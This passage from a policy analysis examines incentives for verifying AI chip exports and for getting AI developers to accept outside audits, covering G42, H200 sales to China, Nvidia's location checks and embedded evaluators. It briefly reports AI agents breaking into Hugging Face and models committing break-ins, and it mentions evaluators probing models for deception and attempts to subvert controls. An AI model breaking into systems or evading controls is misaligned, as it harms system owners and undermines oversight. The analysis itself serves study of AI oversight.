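EnterpriseAM also suggests that Washington may have written the clause to have a way out if chips reach China, to gain leverage over the $1.4 trillion that the UAE has promised to invest in the United States, or to get a stake in G42. Only the first motive would make renewal depend on verification. If G42 could pass every check and still lose its chips in a dispute over investment, it would have less reason to accept expensive checks. The threat to withhold chips also has limits, since Microsoft and the American private equity company Silver Lake own shares in G42, and the UAE has invested in Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

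Chips were only part of what the two governments could offer each other. Mondaq quotes the Bureau justifying the UAE's new status by the two countries' military partnership and Emirati efforts to prevent smuggling. The rule also mentions Emirati help in the American war against Iran, and *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment* (Freifeld, 2026) points to the UAE's growing role in American strategy towards Iran. The UAE relies on American forces for protection and may have accepted the checks partly to keep it, while Washington may have relaxed the licence rules partly to repay Emirati help in the war. The evidence cannot separate these motives from the appeal of the chips, because all of them favour cooperation.

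### The conditions on H200 sales to China

In December 2025 President Trump said he would allow sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a chip from the generation before Blackwell. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) set the terms in January. The Bureau had previously presumed that it would refuse such sales, but it would now consider each application on its merits if the exporter provided several assurances.

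- The Chinese buyer screens its own customers to keep out forbidden users, and explains how.
- The exporter lists any companies from China, Russia, Iran and several other countries that will rent the chips remotely.
- No military or military-intelligence user will have access.
- A buyer that rents out computing power will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips to users missing from the licence, unless the Bureau agrees.
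- An independent American laboratory tests a sample of the chips before they leave the United States.

China also could not receive more than half the computing power that American customers had bought in the same type of chip. The US government would take 25 percent of Nvidia's sales.

The laboratory would examine only the chips. For everything else, including information about the buyer, the Bureau would start from what Chinese buyers told Nvidia and Nvidia told the Bureau. The Bureau promised to confirm these claims by "any methods it deems appropriate", but American officials need China's Ministry of Commerce to arrange their visits to Chinese buildings. The rule therefore required a lot of information but little guaranteed access.

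Mint reported that some sceptics expected the guarantees to be ineffective because buyers such as Tencent have alleged links to the Chinese military. *NVIDIA (NVDA) Must Comply with Strict U.S. Licensing Terms* (Tahir, 2026), an investor article that relays a Reuters report, described Nvidia as resisting the customer checks in February. Nvidia may therefore have caused some of the early delay.

### Why Chinese companies ordered so few

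On the day that Helberg praised G42, David Peters, the head of export enforcement at the Commerce Department, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee that Nvidia had not yet sold any H200s to China, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026). The Korea Times' *The Nvidia scandal brings scrutiny of Chinese access to American chip technology* cites records from the same committee showing that American chipmakers had approval to sell about 880,000 less advanced chips to Chinese buyers, including H200s and a comparable chip from AMD, so a lack of permission does not explain the low sales that followed. In August Nvidia put its revenue from sales to Chinese data centres near zero. On 20 November the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, spoke of a "paucity of orders", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions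 should involve humans, Bessent says*.

In July 2025 China's cybersecurity regulator summoned Nvidia to explain whether the company's chips could give Americans hidden access. TRT World connects the regulator's questions to American plans for tracking chips, and reports that Nvidia firmly denied building any backdoor. Beijing may have objected to verification, but these questions don't establish that. The regulator raised them months before the H200 conditions existed, and they concerned equipment that might spy. A government could refuse a chip it suspects of spying and still let a company name its customers.

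China had also discouraged purchases of a chip that came with no American customer checks. In September 2025 the Financial Times reported that the regulator had told large technology companies to stop buying Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000D, which was designed for China and needed no export licence. The chip was weaker than the H200, so China gave up less by refusing it, but the case still suggests that the H200 conditions were not the main obstacle. The timing also suggests this, since Roy (2026), in *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*, noted on the day the conditions came out that David Sacks, a White House adviser, was already describing China as "rejecting" the H200.

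There is better evidence that Beijing objected to dependence on American technology, because American officials and executives had openly said they wanted it. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said on television in July 2025 that he wanted Chinese developers to become "addicted" to American technology. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has argued that sales would keep Chinese companies dependent on American products, while bans would force them to develop their own. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the H200 terms, it quoted its head, Jeffrey Kessler, as saying that sales would strengthen "the American technology ecosystem". A Chinese official who believed these statements could have turned down the chips without considering the customer checks.

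Or Beijing may simply have wanted customers for Chinese chips. Bessent said China was trying to build its own chip industry and was probably many years behind. He had an interest in presenting American policy as a success, so his account is weak evidence of Chinese motives. Wanting customers is also hard to distinguish from fearing dependence, because either motive would lead Beijing to steer buyers towards Chinese suppliers.

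Chinese companies evidently still wanted American chips. They lease about 65 percent of the data centre capacity in Johor, Malaysia, according to S&P Global. American authorities are investigating whether Megaspeed, a Singapore-based cloud company, sent chips to China. La República's *Nvidia endurece los controles sobre sus chips en el extranjero* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal estimate that Megaspeed sent about $12 billion worth between March 2024 and June 2025.

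Renting abroad made the H200 offer less attractive. Suppose an H200 in China is worth 10 to a company, meeting the American conditions reduces that value by 3, and renting a better chip in Malaysia is worth 8. The company gains 7 by buying and 8 by renting, so it rents, even though it would accept the checks if it had no alternative. The United States could make the company want to buy either by making renting harder, so that it is worth only 4, or by dropping the conditions, so that buying is worth the full 10.

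| Change in American policy | If the checks put buyers off | If Beijing refused dependence | If renting was better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops the customer checks | Orders rise | Orders stay low | Orders rise |
| Restricts renting abroad | Orders stay low | Orders stay low | Orders rise |

The United States restricted renting in November 2026, too recently for any effect on orders to show by early December. Continued low orders would not settle the question either, because buyers might still dislike the checks. On present evidence, a wish to avoid dependence explains the missing orders better than a refusal of verification does, but nobody has offered China the same chips without the checks.

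### Nvidia's location checks

The November rule requires overseas data centres to account for their customers. It came amid a scandal over Huang's relationship with a former Megaspeed executive, which also led to demands in Congress for tighter controls. Nvidia had resisted such controls for years, but it now began to impose its own checks.

Early that month, Nvidia used access to chips as an inducement. *Nvidia закручивает гайки* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that cloud companies in Southeast Asia had to register with Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence service to become official partners. Partners have better access to scarce chips. Companies that declined to register could still buy chips, but without that advantage.

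On 30 November Nvidia announced that it would require certain AI cloud companies outside the United States to use the service. The companies would have to show Commerce Department auditors which chips they had and where, according to CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers*. Nvidia also said it would visit customers after delivery to check that the chips were still there. The service already covered more than 100,000 chips.

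The customer installs software that collects data such as a chip's temperature and power use and sends the readings to a service that Nvidia runs. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026) explains that each chip signs the readings using a digital certificate from the factory. Nvidia can then estimate the chip's location from how long messages take to travel. The system has no satellite locator or remote off switch, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*.

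The timing works because a signal travels through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a chip answers a server in Singapore within 10 milliseconds, the signal travelled at most 2,000 kilometres there and back, so the chip must be within 1,000 kilometres. That rules out Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres away. A slow network can make a chip seem further away than it is, but the chip can seem closer only if someone copies its signing key and answers from another machine.

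TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) points out that Nvidia gave no starting date and did not explain how audits would confirm a chip's location. It also notes that a chip's location does not reveal who is using it. World Journal, citing CNBC, reports that Nvidia has been asking cloud companies for assurances that restricted companies will not use their chips remotely.

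Cloud companies outside China will probably accept these checks, since few of them could replace Nvidia's chips. China's regulator had already questioned Nvidia about hidden access, so checks that help win American approval for a sale may make Chinese officials less willing to allow the purchase.

Congress was considering whether to put such checks into law. The Standard described several bills on 2 December, and their supporters hoped to attach some of the proposals to an annual defence bill.

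| Bill | What it would do |
|---|---|
| Chip Security Act | Make chipmakers track advanced chips and report suspected diversion |
| Remote Access Security Act | Let the Commerce Department regulate the renting of chips abroad |
| AI Overwatch Act | Give Congress a larger role in changes to export rules |
| Match Act | Press allies to stop selling China advanced chipmaking equipment and servicing it |

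A tracking law would make the threat to withhold chips more believable, as the delisting law did for the threat to delist Chinese companies over audits. But the AI Overwatch Act could make promises harder to keep. If a president needed Congress to agree before relaxing export rules, he could not confidently offer to do so in return for inspections.

### Whether these checks would show what anyone trains

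Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, distinguish between checks on where chips are, who uses them and whether anyone uses them for a prohibited purpose. They look for methods that could be working in about a year, and suggest that the Bureau, exporters or accredited auditors could carry out the checks.

| Question | G42 | H200 sales to China |
|---|---|---|
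| Where are the chips? | Planned location checks | A description of the buyer's physical security |
| Who uses them? | Access controls and planned user checks | Customer screening and a list of remote users |
| What are they for? | Planned tracking of authorised work | Assurances against military use and limits on sharing model weights |

None of these checks would show how large a training run was or how dangerous the resulting model might be. A data centre could pass all of them while training a model beyond an agreed limit, as long as an approved company did the training in an approved country. G42's plan to track its computing comes closest to the records inspectors would need, but its stated purpose is to prevent unauthorised use.

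Avellar and Grunewald think such methods could also help monitor future international agreements on AI. That seems plausible, because inspectors would have to know where the chips are before they could account for the work done on them. But going from locating chips to monitoring their use is still a large step. G42 has shown that a company will promise to help prevent smuggling in return for chips, but it is not one of the leading developers and has not had to open a training run that its government considers vital to national security.

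The United States asks foreign buyers to prove where American chips are but does not let them inspect its own data centres. An agreement with China to limit AI development, by contrast, would have to let each side check the other.

### American and Chinese talks on AI

At the first official US-China talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, the Americans wanted to discuss risks, while the Chinese wanted an end to restrictions on chips, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Инструмент не для всех* (2026). The two governments held no further talks of that kind under President Biden.

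When talks resumed in New York in September 2026, the US kept export controls off the agenda, which ruled out the inducement China had asked for most consistently. Stanciuc (2026), in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, reports that Bessent instead proposed that each country warn the other about serious AI accidents and attacks. Nobody offered to lift the controls on better chips in return for inspections, so China's refusal to buy H200s does not show how it would have answered such an offer.

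The two governments agreed later that month to set up a channel for such warnings. It was not yet working by mid-November, according to VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026). In the meantime, the United States, the UAE and eight other countries had signed a declaration on protecting AI technology from theft and smuggling, and a Chinese spokesperson had criticised "exclusive groupings". When Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen that week, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. Bessent described the agreement but mentioned no way to verify it.

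Even a warning channel between the United States and China would need information that neither government reliably has. Lee and Hedlin's *Qué debe incluir un canal de seguridad en materia de IA* points out that no federal law specifically requires American AI companies to report safety incidents or dangerous capabilities. The main federal office for testing AI has a budget of only $15 million a year. China has stricter rules, but it divides supervision among several agencies and has no specialised central body for AI safety. Lee and Hedlin expect binding, verifiable agreements to take a long time.

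Other specialists also expect little. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the September results may be close to the most that US-China relations allow, according to VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*. China is behind in AI but close enough to believe it can catch up, so it has little wish to accept limits now. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* recommends regular contact between technical experts and warns against treating the talks as an arms control negotiation.

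*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models a deal in which the United States and China both hold back. Its results are more encouraging about what the two governments could accept, but only for a limited time. Each gains from the other's restraint, and that gain can outweigh the cost of verification, so neither needs to receive chips or money. But each must be able to discover a secret advance early enough to respond. As the time available to respond shrinks, monitoring has to detect cheating faster and becomes more expensive, until it costs more than restraint is worth.

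In an invented example, each side gains 10 from mutual restraint and wants a 90 percent chance of discovering a secret project before it is too late. Monitoring costs 20 multiplied by the chance of detecting the project in any one month.

| Time left to respond | Monthly chance of detection needed | Cost of monitoring | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 17% | 3.5 | Deal |
| 4 months | 44% | 8.8 | Deal |
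| 2 months | 68% | 13.7 | No deal |

The costs here include only the monitoring itself. If inspections also reveal secrets worth 3 to each side, the deal already fails at four months. The United States could make up for a loss of that size to China by selling it better chips. China has no comparable technology to offer in return, so the benefit to the United States would have to come from China's restraint.

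## Whether legal protection and market access bring AI companies to accept outside audits

A government can offer a company more than it can offer a rival state, because it writes the laws the company operates under. In return for accepting an outside audit, it can limit lawsuits against the company, supervise it lightly, or allow it to sell to public agencies. Insurers can also charge less to companies that let outsiders check their products.

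| Inducement | Who offers it | What outsiders would examine | Have leading developers taken it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help in lawsuits | California | Internal controls | Not yet possible |
| Simpler supervision | European Commission | The most capable models | Most have, but Meta declined |
| Government contracts | US federal agencies | Cybersecurity | Yes, partly through cloud companies |
| Cheaper insurance | Private insurers | Finished products | Apparently not |

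None of these rewards explains the deepest access developers have given so far, which they gave in the autumn of 2026 with no evident benefit in return.

### California's legal shield

The first AI version of California's Senate Bill 813 offered developers legal protection in exchange for audits. The state's attorney general would have approved private bodies to certify AI models. If a certified model injured someone or damaged property, the developer would have had an affirmative defence, which can defeat a claim even when the facts alleged are true. CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), which tracks the bill's drafts, shows that legislators then weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have assumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise.

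Neither protection survived in the law that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, which says only that an audit performed to a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm. American courts already tend to treat compliance with an industry standard as evidence of care, but not conclusive evidence, so the clause may add little. *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors*, a law-firm analysis on Mondaq, says the clause's exact meaning is unclear but courts may count an audit in a developer's favour. An audit could also hurt a developer, since a report of faults that the developer never fixed would help the plaintiff.

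Suppose a developer faces a 10 percent chance of a $1 billion lawsuit and, without an audit, would lose half of such suits. Its expected loss without an audit is $50 million. An audit would cost it $15 million in fees and disclosed secrets.

| Effect of the audit | Chance of losing a suit | Expected saving | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete defence | 0% | $50 million | Accepts |
| Presumption of reasonable care | 25% | $25 million | Accepts |
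| One piece of evidence among others | 45% | $5 million | Refuses |

The stronger versions rewarded audits with immunity instead of public money, which took away the legal claims of people whom the model later harmed. If a certificate were issued carelessly, those people would get nothing and the developer would have less reason to be careful.

Legislators narrowed the audit as well as the reward. An earlier draft defined the audit as a check on whether a model met the state's minimum legal requirements for safety, reliability or security. The enacted definition covers the internal controls and processes a company needs to comply with state law, so an auditor could complete the audit without testing a model. The state will separately designate "independent verification organizations", which must show that they can assess a model's risks, but no developer has to hire one.

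No developer could have taken the offer by December 2026, because California had not yet designated any verifiers. The law gave the state until 2028 to set the criteria, but Newsom issued an order moving the deadline up to May 2027. In the same order, he asked experts to consider placing verifiers inside the leading companies.

OpenAI supported SB 813 and a companion bill creating a register of AI auditors, according to Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026). The Business Software Alliance, a trade association, opposed both because it feared conflicting state and national standards. OpenAI's support shows that it could accept a law without legal protection, but this support was easy to give because the law does not require OpenAI to do anything.

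### What signatories of the European code gain

The European Union's AI Act imposes duties on all companies that sell general-purpose AI models in Europe. Its voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, gives them a way to show that they comply. The European Commission has promised signatories less paperwork and more legal certainty. It can also take their commitments into account when it sets fines, which can reach 3 percent of a company's worldwide turnover.

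For the most capable models, signatories promise that qualified independent evaluators, as well as their own staff, will evaluate each model. They may skip the outside evaluation if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they searched early and found no suitable evaluator. They also promise to give some outside researchers free access for testing after release.

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, the one that contains the outside evaluations. Meta refused to sign, saying the code went well beyond the Act. It could still sell in Europe, so the reward for signing is easier supervision rather than market access.

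This is the closest any inducement has come to succeeding with leading developers, but it is hard to say how much access it added. Several signatories already used outside testers. The Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself, or appoint experts to do so, when a company's information is insufficient. A company that expects to be inspected anyway gives up less by agreeing to an inspection whose terms it knows.

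### Contracts and insurance

Companies routinely accept outside audits when they want to sell to the US government. Under FedRAMP, the federal programme for approving cloud services, an independent assessor examines a supplier's security controls before agencies can use the service widely. In 2025 Anthropic's Claude became available to agencies through Amazon and Google services that had this approval. The assessors look at things like passwords, encryption and the handling of break-ins. They don't ask whether a model could help someone build a weapon, and they have no reason to study how the company trained it. The disclosure cost D is small and the market is large, so suppliers have good reason to agree.

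Insurance has so far led companies to accept outside audits only for narrower products. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in 2025, tests AI agents (systems that carry out tasks for a user) against its own standard and arranges insurance for those that pass. ElevenLabs, which makes synthetic voices, announced such a policy in early 2026.

A leading developer has less to gain from an insurance discount, because insurers are reluctant to cover its largest risks. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had at most about $300 million of cover for AI risks. If that cover cost 5 percent a year (an invented rate), the premium would be $15 million and a discount of a fifth would save $3 million, which would not persuade a company to show outsiders its training methods.

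### Access without payment

In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the US AI Safety Institute, later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, test their major new models before and after release. The companies received expert testing but no money. OpenAI said in September 2025 that the centre had found two security flaws in its ChatGPT Agent product, and that OpenAI had fixed them within one business day.

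An executive order of June 2026 extended this kind of arrangement by letting the federal government vet the most advanced systems for national security risks for up to a month before release. Participation is voluntary, according to Newsday. An earlier draft had asked for 90 days (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026), so the final order was easier for companies to accept. In September the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others complained in a letter to President Trump that the framework for these reviews was confidential, which makes it hard to judge how much access companies have given.

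On 29 September the heads or senior executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal controls, an internal team to check those controls, an independent outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee all of it. The accord is one page long and no court can enforce it. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his 'super intelligence' accord* reports that the heads of Microsoft and AMD attended without signing. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord names no common auditor or method, so each company can choose its own auditor and tests. Among the four degrees of acceptance, the accord counts as a signature.

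In September Anthropic promised to place independent evaluators inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it. In October Anthropic gave six employees of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, office space, company computers and roughly the same access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it could not publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it was commercially sensitive or useful to attackers. Evaluators could see more of this material and publish their conclusions.

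The two sides had bargained mainly over publication. Reuters had reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both wanted significant control over what evaluators could say because they feared losing trade secrets. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* relays this report and the terms Anthropic accepted. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can remove narrowly defined details, and METR can publicly object to a removal without revealing those details. METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged documents or the architecture of the models. Other evaluators get less favorable terms. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

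In November, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Six Apollo researchers would work inside the company for four months, looking for signs that models try to subvert the controls on them. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* relays a TechCrunch report that OpenAI would choose which employees the researchers could speak to. OpenAI could also withhold information to protect security or intellectual property, but not just because it was unflattering.

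| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| What they see | Roughly what the company's own risk assessors see | What they need to test agreed claims about selected models |
| What stays closed | Customer data, privileged documents, model architecture | Whatever OpenAI withholds on the agreed grounds |
| What they publish | Findings, with narrow redactions | Conclusions, sometimes without the evidence |
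| Right to describe the limits | Yes | Yes |

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that these terms fall short of the employee-level access that Altman had promised. He also quotes Apollo as saying that it cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) treats this right to explain its own limits as essential to the deal.

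Among the other assignments, METR will study misbehaviour during OpenAI's largest training run of one type and set its own priorities within that run. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of whether OpenAI's own tests catch deception and manipulation. Goodfire will write mainly for OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its work looks much like ordinary contracting.

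### What moved the companies

The simple inequality applies only when a party loses nothing by refusing inspection. By September 2026, these companies did stand to lose something. If R is what a company loses by refusing, the company accepts when qP + R ≥ D + H, so a large enough R can lead it to accept even when P is zero.

The summer's security incidents raised R by giving customers and politicians a reason to doubt the companies' own assurances. OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models. But METR, an outside evaluator, had already examined several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, so the incidents better explain the deeper access than the existence of outside review.

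Expected regulation probably mattered too. The accord says its measures may later become law, and its signatories will meet to develop common standards. A company that already has evaluators on site can argue that its arrangement should be the model. On the day Newsom signed SB 813, OpenAI called for mandatory national safety requirements, which would also bind its competitors.

California sued OpenAI in the same week that the company announced its assessors. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, alleged 80 incidents that showed a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* concludes that political pressure forced OpenAI to act and presents this as the company's own admission, but the sentence it quotes says only that the assessments support OpenAI's commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz writes that nobody was forcing OpenAI to do anything. The lawsuit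 can't have started the process, because Altman made his promise in September and Transluce dated its announcement 13 November.

Share offerings are a weaker explanation. Reuters reported in October 2025 that OpenAI was preparing for one, and the Financial Times reported in December that Anthropic had hired lawyers to prepare for one. A company that sells shares has to describe its risks, and a respected evaluator might reassure investors, but an unfavourable report just before the sale would worry them. Neither company has cited an offering as a reason for admitting evaluators.

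Reputation and the threat of law therefore seem to have done more than any specific reward to bring companies to accept outside audits. The companies also kept D down by negotiating over what evaluators could see and publish. Anthropic and OpenAI signed the same accord and faced similar criticism but gave evaluators different amounts of access, so a company's leaders evidently have some choice in how they respond to such pressure.

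### Illinois's compulsory audit

Illinois requires large AI developers to undergo outside audits instead of leaving the choice to them. Its Senate Bill 315, enacted in 2026, is the first American law to do so. It applies to companies that develop the most advanced models and had more than $500 million in revenue the year before, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). The audits are annual and start in 2028 at the earliest.

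The Illinois law requires more disclosure than California's voluntary scheme. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a developer must give the auditor everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of documents it redacts for publication. The auditor then checks whether the developer complies with the law and has adequate internal controls. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the auditor must have technical expertise in AI safety. The public will see a summary and a redacted report.

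The penalties are low for companies of this size. A summary by the software reseller Carahsoft lists maximum penalties of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. For a developer just above the revenue threshold, $3 million is 0.6 percent of a year's revenue. A company with secrets worth more than that might be tempted to obstruct the auditor and pay the penalty, although openly defying a state law would damage its reputation and invite stricter rules.

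Even under this law, the developer hires the auditor. The law forbids the auditor to have a financial interest in the developer, but the auditor presumably wants to be rehired the next year and so has a reason to avoid displeasing the developer.

### How to pay an auditor

*Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) formally models the auditor's incentives in a market where AI companies buy oversight from private regulators. The companies are racing to build a valuable system. Skipping safety work makes a company faster but risks a disaster. The regulators choose between thorough, expensive checks and cheap ones that miss more. Over time, companies and regulators copy whatever has earned others the most. The government cannot inspect everyone itself, but it decides how to reward the regulators.

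Bova and colleagues recommend paying every regulator unless the government finds that the regulator missed unsafe behaviour it should have detected. They find that paying a bounty for each unsafe company caught can easily fail, because companies learn to behave safely only when they face a thorough regulator, which then catches nobody and earns nothing.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, the reward is 10, a thorough check costs 3, and a lax check costs nothing but catches only 20 percent of unsafe companies. Companies are safe under thorough regulators and unsafe under lax ones.

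| Payment rule | Thorough regulator earns | Lax regulator earns |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty for each catch | −3 | 2 |
| Payment unless the government finds a miss, and it finds all of them | 7 | 2 |
| The same, but the government finds half of the misses | 7 | 6 |
| The same, but the government finds 30 percent of the misses | 7 | 7.6 |

Careful auditing pays only if the government discovers more than about 38 percent of the problems auditors miss. The government might find them by repeating some of the checks or by investigating accidents, but with the most dangerous models, an accident would come too late.

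SB 813 contains a crude version of the recommended rule. A verifier can lose its designation if it fails to follow standards or misstates something in its reports. But the law doesn't require the state to repeat any of a verifier's tests, so the state may seldom learn of these failures.

The model assumes that companies must submit to a regulator and lose no secrets by doing so. It therefore describes how to keep auditors honest once they have access, but offers little on how to get companies to admit them. *Mediating Artificial Intelligence Developments through Negative and Positive Incentives* (Han, Pereira, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021), a related paper by the same authors, compares rewards with penalties for the companies themselves. It finds that penalties can suppress useful innovation when the danger is low, a problem that rewards for safe companies mostly avoid.

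### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

A field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat tested whether auditors tell the truth about the companies that pay them. Many industrial plants there must submit a yearly pollution audit to the state regulator, and they used to choose and pay their auditors directly. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) worked with the regulator to change this for some of the plants and reported the results in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*.

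The experiment randomly divided 473 plants into two groups of about equal size. One group kept the old system, while four things changed for the other over two years.

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit.
- Independent engineers repeated a random sample of the auditor's readings soon afterwards.
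- In the second year, the auditor earned more if its readings matched the engineers' readings.

Under the old system, auditors' readings bunched just below the legal limit. Auditors reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (soot and dust), while the engineers' measurements showed that 59 percent did. About 29 percent of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. The reform cut that share by about 80 percent, to roughly 6 percent.

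Some auditors worked in both groups and reported more truthfully under the new rules, so it is unlikely that the old system merely had worse auditors. The plants also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the plants that had polluted the most.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from assigning auditors at random. But the comparison was randomized and the researchers could measure the truth, so it is strong evidence that an audit can be nearly worthless when the inspected party picks and pays the auditor.

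The AI arrangements resemble the old Gujarat system. SB 813 lets a verifier take market-rate fees from the company it assesses. It forbids fees that depend on the result, but a verifier can still expect to lose a customer by being strict. Anthropic and OpenAI also choose their own evaluators. METR has long said that it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations, but it still depends on them for the access it needs to do its work.

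METR and Apollo have an advantage over the Gujarati auditors because they depend on a reputation for candour and can tell the public what they were not allowed to see, whereas the auditors reported to a state office. But a lenient evaluator would be harder to catch than a lenient auditor. An engineer can repeat a soot measurement with a probe in a chimney, while nobody has an equally simple way to check a judgment that a model is unlikely to deceive its developer.

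If AI oversight copied the Gujarat reform, a regulator would assign evaluators by lottery, a common fund would pay them, and a second team would repeat some of their work. American inspectors already recheck the work of firms that audit companies, though the companies still choose and pay those firms. Only a few organisations can now evaluate leading models, so the lottery would have few candidates. The second team would also need access to the same secrets as the first.

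A developer would therefore want more in return for an honest audit. Suppose it values a legal benefit at 4. It puts the burden of disclosure at 3 if it can pick an evaluator it trusts, and at 5 if a regulator sends an evaluator it doesn't know and then a second team. It would accept the first kind of audit but refuse the second, which is the kind the Gujarat results support. A government that wants the second kind has to raise the benefit above 5, penalise refusal by more than 1, or require the audit by law.
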